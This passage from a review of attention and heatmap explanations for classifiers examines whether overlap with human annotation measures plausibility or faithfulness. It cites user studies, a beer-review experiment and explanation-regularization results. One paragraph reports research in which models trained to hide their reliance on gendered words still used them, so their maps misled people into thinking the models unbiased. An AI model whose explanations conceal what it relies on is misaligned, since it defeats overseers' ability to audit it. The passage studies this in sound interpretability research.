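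The same study included heatmaps from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Across all the study's ImageNet pictures, users with these heatmaps were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with only the confidence score. Users can thus be about as accurate with a heatmap that contains no information about the model as with a real explanation.

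Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also doubt that a map's agreement with annotation predicts how much it helps users, but they cite earlier work for this. Their own experiments, with 1,150 participants, tested whether maps helped people predict a classifier's output on new images. They found that a common faithfulness score did not predict how much the maps helped.

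In one of their experiments, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. After studying examples with Grad-CAM maps, participants predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen the examples without maps. An annotator asked to justify the label "wolf" would mark the animal, so a map that highlighted the snow would have very low recall, even though it showed participants what they needed to predict the output.

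### Evidence from text

Fewer of these studies concern text. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which judges decided whether the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8, but this does not show that people prefer maps with higher recall or specificity. Mohankumar and colleagues came closer to separating the two errors by asking people to compare heat maps for completeness and correctness, but the maps came from different models and so could differ in both errors at once.

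Other experiments measured what people did with the explanations. Carton and colleagues cite one on online toxicity in which attention-based explanations did not help people detect a classifier's mistakes. Giang Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations improved joint performance because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. *HoT* found a similar effect of highlighting in 2025. If highlights persuade people even when the answer is wrong, how persuasive they are must depend on more than how well they match a correct annotation.

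Recent work on text, including papers by Dhaini and colleagues and by Muscato and colleagues, still tends to estimate plausibility from overlap with human annotation. A direct test would show people maps with known recall and specificity and ask how convincing they find them.

### What a count of tokens leaves out

A map that overlaps well with human annotation may still not persuade people, partly because recall and specificity count each token separately. Suppose a review includes the sentence "The soup was not good and the service was far too slow", and annotators marked "not good" and "far too slow". One map selects "far", "too" and "slow", and another selects "good", "far" and "too". Both have a recall of 3/5 and a specificity of 1, but the first gives a complete reason for a negative label, while the second highlights "good" without "not".

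Overlap scores can also count a near-synonym as an error. If a review calls a room both "dirty" and "filthy" and the annotators marked only "filthy", a map that selects only "dirty" gets one false negative and one false positive, even though a reader would probably accept either word. Muscato and colleagues list this failure to account for meaning among the weaknesses of overlap scores.

Scores that compare meanings may agree better with people's ratings, but they are unlikely to agree closely. *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (2022) cites a study of explanations written as sentences, in which every automatic score correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The strongest correlation was for BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context.

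Recall and specificity also don't depend on the strength or order of the weights of tokens that have passed the cut-off. In the original map of the ten-token restaurant review, "cold", "rude" and "brought" have rescaled weights of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.56. If "cold" and "brought" swapped weights, both rates would stay the same, but "brought" would become the most prominent word in a shaded display. AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.79.

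### Why agreement cannot show what the model used

A model can reach the same answer as a person for a different reason. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built a data set that guaranteed this. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, so that the opinions in the text no longer predicted the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to predict more than 97% of the labels correctly, which it could do only by using the articles.

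No annotator would mark "the" as a reason for liking a beer, so if a network relies only on "the", a faithful map of it would have a recall of about 0. A map with perfect recall would highlight words that the network didn't use.

The actual attention map was not faithful either. Although the articles predicted the label, they received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words, possibly because the vectors for neighbouring words already carried information about the articles. Networks that perform equally well can also produce very different maps. The researchers trained the network 11 times on a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Every network was more than 97% accurate, but the share of attention on those articles averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

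Recall can measure faithfulness if the reference is the set of tokens that the model must have used. The formula is the same, but the reference comes from the experiment's design instead of people's opinions. Zhou and colleagues computed precision and recall this way for networks that first select words and then classify from the selection alone. With the articles as the reference, most of these networks had nearly the best possible scores.

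Training can also make words less prominent in an attention map even though the model still uses them. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) penalized attention to gendered words, such as pronouns, while training models that relied on them. The models kept using these words, but the maps no longer highlighted them, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

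*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the general mistake as confirmation bias, in which people see a map of the features they would have used themselves and conclude that the map is correct. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) also lists the use of human annotation as ground truth among the evaluation methods with logical traps.

### Training a map to agree

Explanation regularization, such as the Rennes group's supervised attention, adds a term to the training objective that penalizes differences between a model's explanation and human annotation. This is meant to help the model learn to rely on the annotated words, and so perform better on new kinds of text.

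Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training a transformer on film-review sentences and examining it with explanation methods that were not used in training. The annotation came from applying a rule to people's sentiment ratings of phrases. The table gives the AUROC of each method's map against this annotation. The last row instead gives the classifier's F1 on test sentences, which measures how well it classifies them.

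| Map or score | Ordinary training | Penalty on last-layer attention | Agreement forced on attention across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Input × gradient | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| ALTI | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| DecompX | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| F1 of the classifier | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.911 |

Input × gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each token, while ALTI and DecompX trace each token's contribution through the layers. The ordinary penalty raised the AUROC of the last-layer attention map from 0.36 to 0.79 but hardly affected the other maps. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had satisfied the penalty without relying much more on the annotated words. This is possible because the last layer can put its attention weight on the annotated positions while the vectors there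 carry information from other words.

The last column shows a stricter form of training, which required attention combined across all layers to agree closely with the human annotations. This changed every map, so the model probably relied more on the annotated words. But its F1 fell by about 3 points on film-review sentences and by 2 points on Yelp reviews, whereas the ordinary penalty on last-layer attention had slightly improved average performance on new kinds of text. Greater reliance on the annotated words is therefore unlikely to explain that improvement.

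These explanation methods are imperfect measures of reliance, and the experiment used one model and one task. But Herrewijnen and colleagues found that training attention on random tokens helped classification just as much, which also suggests that a high score need not mean the model used those tokens. A high score is especially weak evidence of faithfulness when attention was trained to match human annotations, because that training rewards high scores.

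### Are the annotated words enough for the model?

A map with perfect recall and specificity selects exactly the annotated tokens, so a test of the annotation is also a test of that map. Carton and colleagues tested human annotation from six collections on four kinds of model, using two measures:

sufficiency = 1 − fall in confidence when the model receives only the annotated tokens

comprehensiveness = fall in confidence when the model receives only the other tokens

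Comprehensiveness is the fall in a model's confidence when the words people marked are removed, with any rise counted as zero. For RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT and the most accurate of the four models on most collections, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. If the model's confidence in its answer was 0.95 on the full text, it would still be between 0.45 and 0.65 without any of the marked words. An attention map that matched the human annotation perfectly would therefore leave out much of what the model could use.

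The results also depended on the model. In five of the six collections, the annotation was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two simpler methods. The annotation was the same for all three models, so a map's agreement with it cannot establish how faithful the map is to any one of them.

These tests have faults of their own. In a collection of Wikipedia comments, annotators marked nothing in comments without a personal attack, yet this empty annotation had high sufficiency. The reason was that RoBERTa predicted "no attack" even for a blank text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how far the annotation improves on a blank text:

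normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency of annotation − sufficiency of blank text) / (1 − sufficiency of blank text)

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.90 on a blank text and 0.91 on the annotated words. Sufficiency is 0.96, which looks excellent, but normalized sufficiency is only 0.2, because the annotated words recover just 0.01 of the 0.05 difference in confidence between the full and blank texts. Both measures could also fluctuate considerably during training after the model's accuracy had settled.

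Comparisons between models also give mixed results. In Muscato and colleagues' main results for HateXplain, the model whose map agreed best with the annotation had a token F1 of 0.68. Its comprehensiveness, this time measured on the tokens its own map selected, was 0.41. Another model had a higher comprehensiveness, 0.48, but a token F1 of only 0.50. On the Portuguese collection, a single model was best on both measures. The model that agrees best with the annotation can therefore also be the most faithful, but a researcher has to measure both to find out.

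### Why measure overlap at all?

Once people have annotated a collection, researchers can score maps from any number of models against the same reference with almost no extra work. Mohseni and colleagues point out that user ratings, by contrast, apply only to the explanations that people saw, so a new model may need a new round of ratings. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) adds that sufficiently large studies with people are expensive, and that automatic tests based on a model's behaviour make different models difficult to compare.

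Cost is a weaker argument against user studies when ordinary online workers can do the judging. Colin and colleagues say that testing one explanation method in one of their scenarios costs about $50. Radiologists or hospital coders would cost far more. No user study could supply a score after every training step, as a penalty based on annotation does.

Overlap also helps find faults. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues found recurrent networks gave significant attention to punctuation in several data sets. A map that selects a lot of punctuation will tend to have low specificity, and a list of the false positives will show why. The experimenter can then change the punctuation and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model was relying on something it probably should not use, and if it does not, the map is a poor explanation of the model.
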